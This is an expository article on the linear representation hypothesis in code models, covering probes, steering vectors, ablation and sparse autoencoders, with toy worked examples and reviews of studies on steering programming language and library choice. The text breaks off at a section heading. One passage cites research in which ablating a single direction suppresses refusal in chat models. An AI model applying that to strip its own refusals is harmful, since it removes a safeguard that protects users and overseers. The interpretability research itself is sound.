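# The linear representation hypothesis and its limits for properties of code: typing, error handling and programming language

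## Activations, directions and steering in code models

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks such as language models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of their activations. If this is true of a concept, a researcher with access to the activations can measure the concept by projecting them onto its direction, and change it by adding a vector along that direction. The hypothesis has several formal versions. To count as representing a property, a direction should be readable, sufficient, necessary, selective and general.

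Code is useful for testing the linear representation hypothesis because every program is written in some language, may or may not declare the types of its data, and may or may not handle errors. A classifier may predict one of these properties from a model's activations, and adding a vector to the activations may change that property in the program the model writes. These are separate findings, and even together they do not establish that the model represents the property by a single direction.

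### One function in several versions

Here is a short Python function that turns a piece of text into a number.

```python
def read_age(text):
    return int(text)
```

A programmer can add type annotations, which declare that the function takes a string and returns an integer.

```python
def read_age(text: str) -> int:
    return int(text)
```

The annotations do not change how this function behaves. According to the Python documentation's *typing* page, the Python runtime does not enforce them. They are used mainly by type checkers, separate programs that look for inconsistent types without running the code.

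Given the text "forty", both versions stop with an exception called ValueError. A try/except block catches it:

```python
def read_age(text):
    try:
        return int(text)
    except ValueError:
        return None
```

The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* page uses the same construction in a loop that asks the user for a number until they enter a valid integer. With the block added, the function can return `None`, so an accurate annotation would be `int | None` instead of `int`.

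In Go, a language from Google, the function looks like this:

```go
func readAge(text string) (int, error) {
    age, err := strconv.Atoi(text)
    if err != nil {
        return 0, err
    }
    return age, nil
}
```

Go requires the types in the first line. Go's *Error Handling* overview explains that the language's designers also chose explicit error results and checks, whereas Python, C++ and Java rely on exceptions. Griesemer (2025) reports in a Go Blog post that the line `if err != nil` is so common in Go programs that complaints about it topped the annual user surveys for years. The Go team has nevertheless stopped pursuing a shorter syntax for error handling for the foreseeable future.

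The first Python version and the Go version therefore differ in language, typing and error handling. Comparing a model's activations on the two will show a difference, but not which of the three properties produced it.

The word "error" can also mean several things. The Python documentation separates syntax errors, which the parser finds, from exceptions such as the ValueError above. A function can also run to the end and return the wrong answer. These are all faults or failures, whereas a try/except block is code, possibly correct, that handles a failure. A model could represent failures without representing the code that handles them, or the reverse.

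### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and stretches of white space. Its basic training task is to predict the next one. For a file with tokens x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises the loss that *aiXcoder-7B* (2024), a paper on a code model of that name, writes out in essentially this form:

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

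The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that follow. To write code, the model produces a probability distribution over the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the program running the model appends it to the text and repeats. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) stress that the result is a sequence of tokens, not a syntax tree. The procedure doesn't guarantee one well-formed function. Models often go on to write several more, so their benchmark *MultiPL-E*, which poses the same programming problems in many languages, cuts the output at markers such as the start of the next definition.

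Many code models also train on a second task, which the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls fill-in-the-middle. The training procedure cuts a span out of a file, and the model predicts it from the text before and after it. This suits type annotations well because the model can process the function body before it predicts an argument's type in the first line.

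Neither task names a programming language. Cassano and colleagues point out that their prompts contain no explicit cue about the target language. The model has to infer it from the syntax of the signature, the vocabulary of the comment and the format of the examples. A model that continues Go code as Go and Python code as Python must distinguish the two languages somewhere in its computation.

The place to look is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this view of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The model first turns each token into a vector. Attention layers then bring in information from other tokens, and layers called multilayer perceptrons transform the vector of each token on its own. Every layer reads from the current vector and adds its output to it:

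h(next layer) = h + (output of this layer)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score for each possible next token, and these scores become the probabilities. Here, an activation is the vector h for one token at one layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, this vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Anything a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a vector halfway through the model can carry information about the programming language to the output.

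The same paper observes that rotating the whole residual stream space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no privileged meaning, which is a good reason to search for a direction that represents "Go" rather than a single coordinate.

Information in these models flows only forward along the text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, one about a bar that closes at four and one about a bar made of metal. At the word "bar", the model cannot yet distinguish them. Similarly, the plain and exception-handling versions of `read_age` share their first line, so their activations are identical across that line. Any trace of the try block can appear only after it, so an experimenter has to choose a later token position to look for it.

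### Reading, adding and removing a direction

Suppose an activation had three coordinates instead of thousands. The numbers here are invented. Activations average (2, 1, 0) on Python prompts and (0, 1, 2) on C++ prompts. A neutral prompt, which describes a task without naming a language, produces the activation (1.5, 1, 0.5), closer to the Python average.

A **linear probe** is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. It computes

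p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Take w = (−1, 0, 1) and b = 0. The score w·h is then −2 for the average Python prompt, 2 for the average C++ prompt and −1 for the neutral one, which gives the neutral prompt a 27% probability of C++. But w = (−1, 0, 0) with b = 1 separates the two averages as well. A successful probe establishes that the information is present at that layer. It does not establish that the model uses it, and it does not settle which direction the model would use.

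The **difference in means** needs no training at all:

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

Here v = (0, 1, 2) − (2, 1, 0) = (−2, 0, 2). The middle coordinate cancels out because both groups share it. Any systematic difference between the groups remains in v, including unintended ones, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) uses matched sets of prompts and averages the activations over the last few tokens of each prompt. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) uses only the activation at the final token before the model predicts a type.

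To steer, the experimenter adds the vector while the model is generating:

h′ = h + αv

The factor α is the **steering strength**, and v, when used this way, is a **steering vector**. With α = 1, the neutral prompt moves to (−0.5, 1, 2.5) and its score rises from −1 to 3, which is further out than the average C++ prompt. Half the strength would have put the score at 1, which is also on the C++ side. Overshooting degrades the output of real models. When Rahman and colleagues raised α from 1 to 4.5 in a test with two plotting libraries, the output became repetitive or incomplete beyond a moderate range.

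Strengths can't be compared directly across papers because some researchers rescale v to length 1 before multiplying it and others don't. In the toy example, v has length 2.83, so a strength of 1 on the raw vector equals a strength of 2.83 on the rescaled one.

**Ablation** removes the part of an activation that lies along v. With v̂ for v rescaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Ablation moves the neutral prompt to (1, 1, 1), where its score is 0. The average Python prompt and the average C++ prompt end up at the same point, so ablation removes the difference between them rather than turning Python into C++.

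| Activation | Coordinates | Score (C++ against Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Average Python prompt | (2, 1, 0) | −2 |
| Average C++ prompt | (0, 1, 2) | 2 |
| Neutral prompt | (1.5, 1, 0.5) | −1 |
| Neutral prompt after adding v | (−0.5, 1, 2.5) | 3 |
| Neutral prompt after ablating v | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The sign of v makes no difference to ablation, as *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) notes in a study of emotional tone in language models. Any ablation experiment needs a control, because deleting part of an activation might do damage whatever that part contains. The study's control was to remove random directions in the same way, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points in any of its three models.

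The toy example is simpler than a real model in two respects. Its readout lies exactly along v, and nothing is computed after its score, whereas a steered activation in a real model passes through all the remaining layers, which are not linear. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to positive and negative sentiment in English text. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from a linear probe and from the difference in means had a cosine similarity of 99.1% (100% would mean the same direction). Ablating a sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone, where the model had apparently collected the sentiment of the preceding words.

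In the same work, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation along the difference-in-means direction. This flipped the model's prediction in 81.8% of cases on simple template sentences, but in 17.4% on real film reviews. A direction can therefore have a large effect on the kind of prompt used to find it but little effect on other text.

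### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods start from a property that the researcher has already chosen. A **sparse autoencoder** starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ, with fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(h) is its activity on the token; together they make up a **feature**. Training sets the vectors eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, so that most features are inactive on any given token.

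In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features tracked type signatures in code. Because the dictionaries leave up to about a third of the variance unexplained, failing to find a feature for a property is weak evidence that the model does not represent the property.

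Features can steer as well. Jørgensen and Hansen fix the activity of one feature at a chosen value α and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because the reconstruction is a plain sum, the whole operation reduces to

h′ = h + (α − fⱼ(h)) dⱼ

which is ordinary steering along dⱼ, except that the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was on that token.

Researchers disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work for detecting concepts and steering. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means at both tasks. Simple prompting steered better than either method. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that the comparison used poorly chosen features. When they chose features using labelled data, steering came close to the performance of a light form of fine-tuning,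 though still not to that of prompting. At least part of the weakness therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding the right feature.

### Why code suits these experiments

Steering experiments need a way to judge whether an output has the intended property. AxBench uses another language model to rate each text 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. These ratings are easy to collect, but they depend on how well one model can assess another's output.

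Code can be checked more strictly. A compiler or parser accepts or rejects a program. A type checker reports which annotations conflict with the rest of the code. A unit test calls a function with a known input and checks the result, for example that `read_age("42")` returns 42. For MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues translated two sets of Python problems into 18 other languages. Their system compiles each output where necessary, runs it under a time limit against tests that the model has not seen, and records success, a syntax error or some other failure. The translated problems also provide prompts that ask for the same thing in different languages, which the difference in means requires.

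One of their examples shows why running the code matters. The task was to return the largest negative and the smallest positive number in a list. If there are no negative numbers, a solution by Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, replaces the empty list with `None`, as the task seems to suggest. It then takes the maximum of `None` and crashes. A person or model reading the code quickly could easily miss this bug.

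These checks are exact only for what they cover. A wrong function can pass a handful of tests, and a type checker can detect few errors in a program without annotations. Researchers also do not always use these checks. Rahman and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, decide which language or library each output used, and they acknowledge that this does not fully measure whether the code is correct. A high success rate for C++ on that measure means that the model classified most outputs as C++, but those outputs may not compile.

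## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The claim that a model encodes a concept as a direction has at least three meanings, which Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). In the *subspace* version, the difference between the representations of matched examples always points the same way. For example, subtracting the representation of a function without exception handling from that of the same function with it should give parallel vectors for `read_age` and for a function that opens a file. In the *measurement* version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the *intervention* version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

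Park and colleagues prove that the three versions coincide under certain conditions, but their proof covers only the last layer of a model.

### From word vectors to next-token probabilities

The subspace version came first. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors that earlier neural language models had learned and found that each relationship between words had its own roughly constant offset. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen".

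This arithmetic works better for some words than for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The survey credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) with popularising the hypothesis under its present name. It counts 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

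Park and colleagues restated the idea for models that predict the next token. The model turns a text x into a vector λ(x), which is the activation at the final token after the last layer. Each token y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y) of its own, taken from the matrix that converts activations into scores. The probability of the next token is then

p(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as anything that can vary in isolation. It specifies each concept with counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A colon and a closing parenthesis form a comparable pair for type annotations. After `def read_age(text`, the colon begins an annotation and the parenthesis leaves the parameter without one.

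The concept has a linear representation among the output vectors if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ̄. The measurement version then follows in one step. In the ratio of two probabilities, the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to 1 cancels out, which leaves

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = c λ(x)·γ̄

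where c is a positive number that depends on the pair. The left side is the log-odds, the quantity that a linear probe estimates before it converts the result into a probability. The same direction γ̄ therefore reads the concept from any context, whichever pair of words is at stake.

A probe trained on examples may learn a direction other than γ̄. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe could use signs of French to predict "male", a correlation that γ̄ would not include. Similarly, a probe for error handling could partly measure whether a program is in Go.

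For steering, Park and colleagues also define two concepts as **causally separable** if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not causally separable from the choice between English and Russian. The choice between Python and Go is also not causally separable from the presence of parameter types, since Go has no functions with untyped parameters.

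A vector λ̄ that steers towards "female" must raise the log-odds above, so λ̄·γ̄ has to be positive. To leave the choice between English and French unchanged, λ̄ must have a dot product of zero with the English-to-French direction, and likewise with the direction for every other causally separable concept. These conditions don't require λ̄ to equal γ̄, so the vector used to change a concept can differ from the direction used to read it.

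### Why the inner product matters

An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, and it determines which vectors count as orthogonal. The ordinary one is the dot product. Park and colleagues show that training gives no reason to prefer the dot product. Multiplying every output vector γ by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector λ by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the scores λ·γ unchanged, along with the predictions and the training loss. But it generally changes the dot product between two concept directions, so the angle computed from that dot product depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

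Two causally separable concepts can satisfy the subspace version perfectly without being orthogonal in the ordinary sense. For example, an invented model with two dimensions and four tokens could have the output vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". Moving from male to female always adds a = (1, 0), and moving from English to French always adds b = (1, 1), but a·b is 1, and orthogonal vectors would have a dot product of 0.

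Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, and call it a **causal inner product**. It has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv for some matrix M. In the example,

M = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

does the job, because Mb = (0, 1) and the dot product of a with (0, 1) is zero.

The same matrix converts reading directions into steering vectors. Suppose the context vector is (−1, −1), which makes "king" the most probable next word. The table compares two ways to steer this vector towards "female".

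| Vector added to the context | Log-odds of "queen" over "king" | Log-odds of "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −2 |
| a = (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Ma = (1, −1) | 0 | −2 |

Adding either a or Ma makes "queen" as likely as "king", but only a also makes French more likely. This side effect comes from the choice of vector, but a researcher who steered with a might conclude that the model cannot separate gender from language.

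In a real model, nobody knows M in advance. Park and colleagues estimate it from the vocabulary:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. The estimate rests on the assumption that causally separable concepts are statistically unrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly drawn word is French, for example, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The corresponding steering vector is λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄. In the four-token model, the covariance matrix is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is exactly 4M. The factor of 4 has no effect on which vectors are orthogonal.

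The assumption determines the inner product except for one positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 for convenience and acknowledge that they have no principle for the choice.

### The experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their account on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender, capital cities and translations between four languages. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which ruled out words such as "princess". Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs.

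They left out each pair in turn, estimated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs, and measured how far the left-out pair pointed along it. For nearly all concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The clear failure was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

They then projected French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto the French-to-Spanish direction, which they had computed only from output vectors. The projections separated the two languages, while projections onto the male-to-female direction did not. They tested steering on 15 short contexts, such as "Long live the". Adding the male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" unchanged. At high enough strengths, the most probable next word became "queen" after "Long live the", but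 "woman" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

The evidence for the causal inner product is more contested. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under it, as the theory predicts. But Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this happens almost everywhere, even where it should not. Randomly chosen directions in a space with many dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. In LLaMA-2's 4,096-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. Multiplying by the inverse covariance can push vectors closer to orthogonality even when the concepts are not causally separable.

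Park and colleagues also found larger inner products among related concepts, such as different verb forms, but this result is less informative because several of those concepts use the same words. If "accept" appears in the pairs for two concepts, the two directions share a component regardless of what the model has learned. Consistent with this, the direction from English to French overlapped with those from French to German and from French to Spanish, but hardly at all with the one from German to Spanish. The steering result is stronger evidence because it concerns the model's predictions and would have failed if the vector had also affected capitalisation.

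Even so, the vector is added to the activation after the last layer, where the only remaining step is the multiplication that produces the scores. The change in log-odds is therefore linear by construction, and the experiment tests only whether the side effects are near zero. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the theory is limited to this layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest separation and the most effective steering in the middle layers. They list the reason for this gap as an open problem. The theorems of Park and colleagues therefore don't guarantee the effect of a steering vector added halfway through a code model.

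Their method also needs suitable word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that no particular pair of tokens corresponds to truthfulness, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. Both problems arise in code. Error handling often spans several lines, so no single next token expresses it. The colon that begins an annotation in Python also begins a block and separates a dictionary's keys from its values. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the formalism to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, but the extension still describes only the last layer.

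### Weak and strong versions, and superposition

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a sparse autoencoder has found it. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence that the rest are linear.

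Lee and colleagues state the strong version as a claim about all features, which makes it easy to refute. Researchers have already found exceptions, such as days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as one of the features that happen not to be linear.

Neither version settles whether types or error handling are directions. The weak version could be true even if only sentiment and gender were directions, and the strong version, if it covers only the vast majority of features, still allows exceptions in code. One result in the survey suggests the answer may vary with the training data. For two language models, Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could recover relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not rarer ones such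 as company and chief executive. Common programming languages might likewise have cleaner directions than rare ones, but the finding is a correlation and concerns facts about the world, not code.

A space with d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a model that represents most features as directions presumably needs far more than that. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called **superposition**. If directions only need to be nearly orthogonal, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the dimension, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains.

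Representing three features in two dimensions makes them interfere with each other. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. When the first two features are both active with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, which sparse autoencoders also assume.

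Steering with a vector for one feature slightly changes the readings of every feature whose direction overlaps with it, and a large steering strength can turn many small overlaps into visible side effects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into linear representation, where the activation is a linear combination of features, and linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover those features. Linear representation does not imply linear accessibility, so a linear probe could fail on a property that the model stores as a direction. Classical results show that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store the features linearly, provided that they can be recovered by a non-linear method.

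### A family of hypotheses

Even when the concept and the layer are fixed, the same direction can mean different things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. The "group" in the title is a set of transformations, such as rotations, that a researcher treats as changing only how a representation is described.

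In the earlier three-coordinate example, the difference in means between Python and C++ was v = (−2, 0, 2) and the probe's weights were w = (−1, 0, 1), so the two pointed in the same direction. Multiplying the first coordinate of every activation by 10 changes the difference in means to (−20, 0, 2). To give the same scores as before, the probe's weights must become (−0.1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two falls from 1 to about 0.2, although the activations contain the same information and the probe makes the same predictions.

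When an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, a difference v between activations becomes Av, while a probe with weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to preserve its scores. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of object. Yao and colleagues show that no general rule for turning probes into steering vectors stays consistent under every such transformation. To compare a probe with a difference between activations, or to steer with a probe's weights, a researcher must choose something more, usually an inner product.

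The conclusions that survive a change of coordinates depend on which transformations are allowed. If any invertible linear map followed by a shift is allowed, parallel differences stay parallel, so the subspace version is still meaningful, but angles are not. If only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling are allowed, cosine similarities are also meaningful. Lengths, and therefore steering strengths, are meaningful only if rescaling is excluded too.

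Researchers cannot always choose freely how to measure angles, because the architecture permits some transformations that change angles without changing the model's output. For example, an attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose preserves these dot products but can change the angles between keys. Those angles therefore depend on the particular parameters and are not determined by the function the model computes. This transformation does not change the residual stream, so the argument does not rule out measuring angles there.

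Yao and colleagues take their main example from a study of how chat models refuse requests, by Arditi and colleagues. Arditi's team computed one difference-in-means vector, then added it to induce refusal and ablated it to suppress refusal. The vector's length matters for addition but not for ablation. Both experiments worked, but they support different claims, and the conclusion that a single direction controls refusal is stronger than either claim.

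Yao and colleagues accept that the angles and lengths in a model with one particular set of parameters are real facts about that model, but they argue that such facts need to recur across training runs before anyone can generalise from them. This seems right for code models, where a steering vector can be useful in one model without being evidence of how models in general represent types.

Lee and colleagues make a compatible proposal from the experimental side. They want every claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the set of inputs, and whether the claim concerns the *formation* of a representation or its *use*. A representation has formed if a linear function can recover the feature from the activations within a stated margin of error. The model uses it if changing the representation produces the corresponding change in the output.

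### Five tests for a direction

These distinctions lead to five tests for a claim that some direction represents a property of code.

| Test | Measurement | Version of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Accuracy of a linear probe on examples outside its training data | Measurement; formation of a representation |
| **Sufficient** | Increase in the share of outputs with the property after adding the vector | Intervention, for the target property |
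| **Necessary** | Decrease in that share after ablating the direction | Use of a representation, which the three versions of Park and colleagues do not cover by ablation |
| **Selective** | Change in other properties after the same addition or ablation | Intervention, for causally separable properties |
| **General** | Results of the other tests on new prompts, tasks and programming languages | Subspace, since the difference should be constant |

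High probe accuracy needs a baseline, because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Lee and colleagues discuss, therefore proposed control tasks in which the labels carry no real information about the input. A probe that does almost as well on the control reveals little about the model. Low accuracy can also mislead. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75%, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, because the model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. A probe for "contains a try block" might fail in the same way if a model instead represents whether the code deals with a possible failure, whatever the syntax.

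A probe may read a property from a direction even when steering along that direction doesn't change the property, because a model may not use everything that a probe can find. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also links unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. As with ablation, the control for steering is a random vector, here one of the same length as the steering vector.

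Success at steering can also be trivial. After the last layer, adding the output vector of the token `try` raises the score of `try` in any model, even one with no general representation of error handling. The resulting program might contain a try block that catches nothing useful. Successful steering therefore does not show that the property can be read from the model's activations or that the vector represents it in general. It is stronger evidence if the vector is added well before the output and the completed program handles the error correctly.

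Sufficiency and necessity are independent too. Suppose a model represents the programming language along two separate directions, and the later layers need only one of them. Adding one can switch the output to Go, but ablating it changes nothing because the other remains. Now suppose a model writes an exception handler only when it represents both that a call can fail and that the program should continue afterwards. Ablating the direction for either one prevents the handler, but adding only one may not produce it.

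Ablation can also alter a property without erasing it, as the four-token model shows. Its steering vector from male to female was (1, −1). In the context (0, 1), "king" and "queen" are equally likely. Ablating the steering vector with the ordinary formula changes the context to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" from 0 to 0.5. This creates a preference for one gender because the amount removed depends on the ordinary dot product with the steering vector, and that vector differs from the direction that measures gender.

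*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compact condition for selectivity. If ℓ is the representation of the context, ℓ̄ the vector for the target property and z any other property that should stay fixed, then

Pr(z | ℓ + αℓ̄) = Pr(z | ℓ)

An experimenter can check only a limited number of such properties. For a vector that adds type annotations, obvious candidates are whether the program still compiles, passes the same unit tests and stays in the same language. The condition cannot fully apply when two properties are not causally separable. For example, a vector that turns untyped Python into Go has to introduce types, so the added types are not evidence against it being a direction for Go.

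A direction may pass every other test on the prompts that produced it and still fail on new ones. The sentiment direction from the previous section came close to this, flipping most predictions on template sentences but few on real film reviews. For code, the most informative way to test generality is to change the syntax. If a direction found from Python's try blocks represents error handling rather than the keyword `try`, it should also distinguish Go functions that check `err` from those that discard it, and adding it should make a model write more of those checks.

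## Programming language and library choice

A prompt can contain a Python function and ask for the same function in Go. Python is the **context language**, the language of the code the model has already processed, and Go is the **output language**, the one it is about to write. A prompt that only describes a task in English may name neither, and the language the model usually writes in that case is its **default language**.

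A probe that separates Python files from C++ files detects the language of the code in the model's input, which is easy because the two languages use different keywords and punctuation. Its success doesn't show that the model represents the language of its output before it starts to write. The model's default language is a tendency across many outputs, so no single activation contains it, but it determines how far a steering vector has to move the model.

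### Default languages

In *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, Sharma and Raman (2025) measured which programming languages five models use by default when a problem doesn't name one. Each model answered 84 programming problems 25 times each. Many of the problems were scientific, such as solving a matrix equation by the Gauss-Seidel method.

| Model | Python | Julia | Java | C++ |
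|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 0 | 76.2% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.8% | 26.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.5% | 35.7% | 0 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.4% | 17.9% | 0 | 4.8% |

All of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 84, so they are probably based on the most frequent language for each problem, not on all 2,100 outputs per model. Sharma and Raman also contradict themselves about the smallest model. They write in one passage that 70–80% of its outputs on nearly every task are in Python, but in the summary they report that Java is its most common language.

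Defaults depend on the problems as well as the model. Julia is a language for numerical computing, and its large share here probably reflects the problems' scientific content. Any steering experiment therefore needs to measure the defaults on its own problems without steering.

### Steering between two languages or libraries

Rahman and colleagues tested whether adding a vector could override such preferences. They studied one pair of languages, Python and C++, and four pairs of libraries: PyTorch and TensorFlow for machine learning, STL and Boost for C++, Matplotlib and Seaborn for plotting, and NumPy and CuPy for numerical arrays.

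At every layer, Rahman and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over its last K tokens and took the difference in means between prompts for the target language or library and prompts for the opposite choice. To choose a layer, they added each layer's vector in turn to all the tokens at that layer and counted the outputs that used the target. They chose the layer using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, so the selection could not inflate the final result. The count ignores quality, so they could have chosen a layer that produced a lot of broken C++. They do not report K or the steering strength α in the main experiments.

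ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the library pairs, 100 for each choice and 100 neutral ones that mentioned neither. For Python and C++, Rahman and colleagues used 162 problems from the MultiPL-E benchmark and made neutral versions by removing the function signature and any other sign of the language. The library vectors therefore capture the difference between requests for one library and requests for another, whereas the Python and C++ vector captures a difference in context language, because its prompts contain code in the two languages. That vector can also make a model answer a neutral prompt in C++, which suggests that the representations of context language and output language at least partly overlap.

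The three models were CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Without steering, they mostly chose common options such as Python and NumPy, and rarely C++, Boost or CuPy. In CodeGemma-7B, steering often determined the choice almost completely for all five pairs. Its effect was similarly strong in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but less consistent across targets, and it was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the relevant representations in Llama may be more entangled with other information.

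The test halves contain 50 prompts for each library pair and 81 for the languages. With one output per prompt, a measured share of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points for libraries and 11 for languages. That is precise enough to detect a switch from almost no C++ to mostly C++, but not to rank models or targets that differ by a few points.

Rahman and colleagues varied the strength α only for CodeGemma-7B on the two plotting libraries. The share of target outputs kept rising even at strengths that made the outputs repetitive or incomplete.

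In a stricter test, the prompt explicitly requested one option while the vector pushed towards the other. Steering still often overrode the request, most reliably when the target was PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL or NumPy. It was weaker and less consistent for Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed the strongest effects overall and the largest difference between common and rare targets.

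These results lack a comparison with random vectors of the same length. In the type prediction experiments in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, random vectors corrected some of the model's predictions, though significantly fewer than the computed vectors did. The comparison matters most when the prompt and the vector conflict. If any large vector disrupted the model's processing of the request, the model would presumably return to its defaults, Python and NumPy, regardless of the vector's direction. Disruption is a poor explanation for the switch from Python to C++ on neutral prompts, though, because that switch moves the model away from its default.

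### Why common targets are easier

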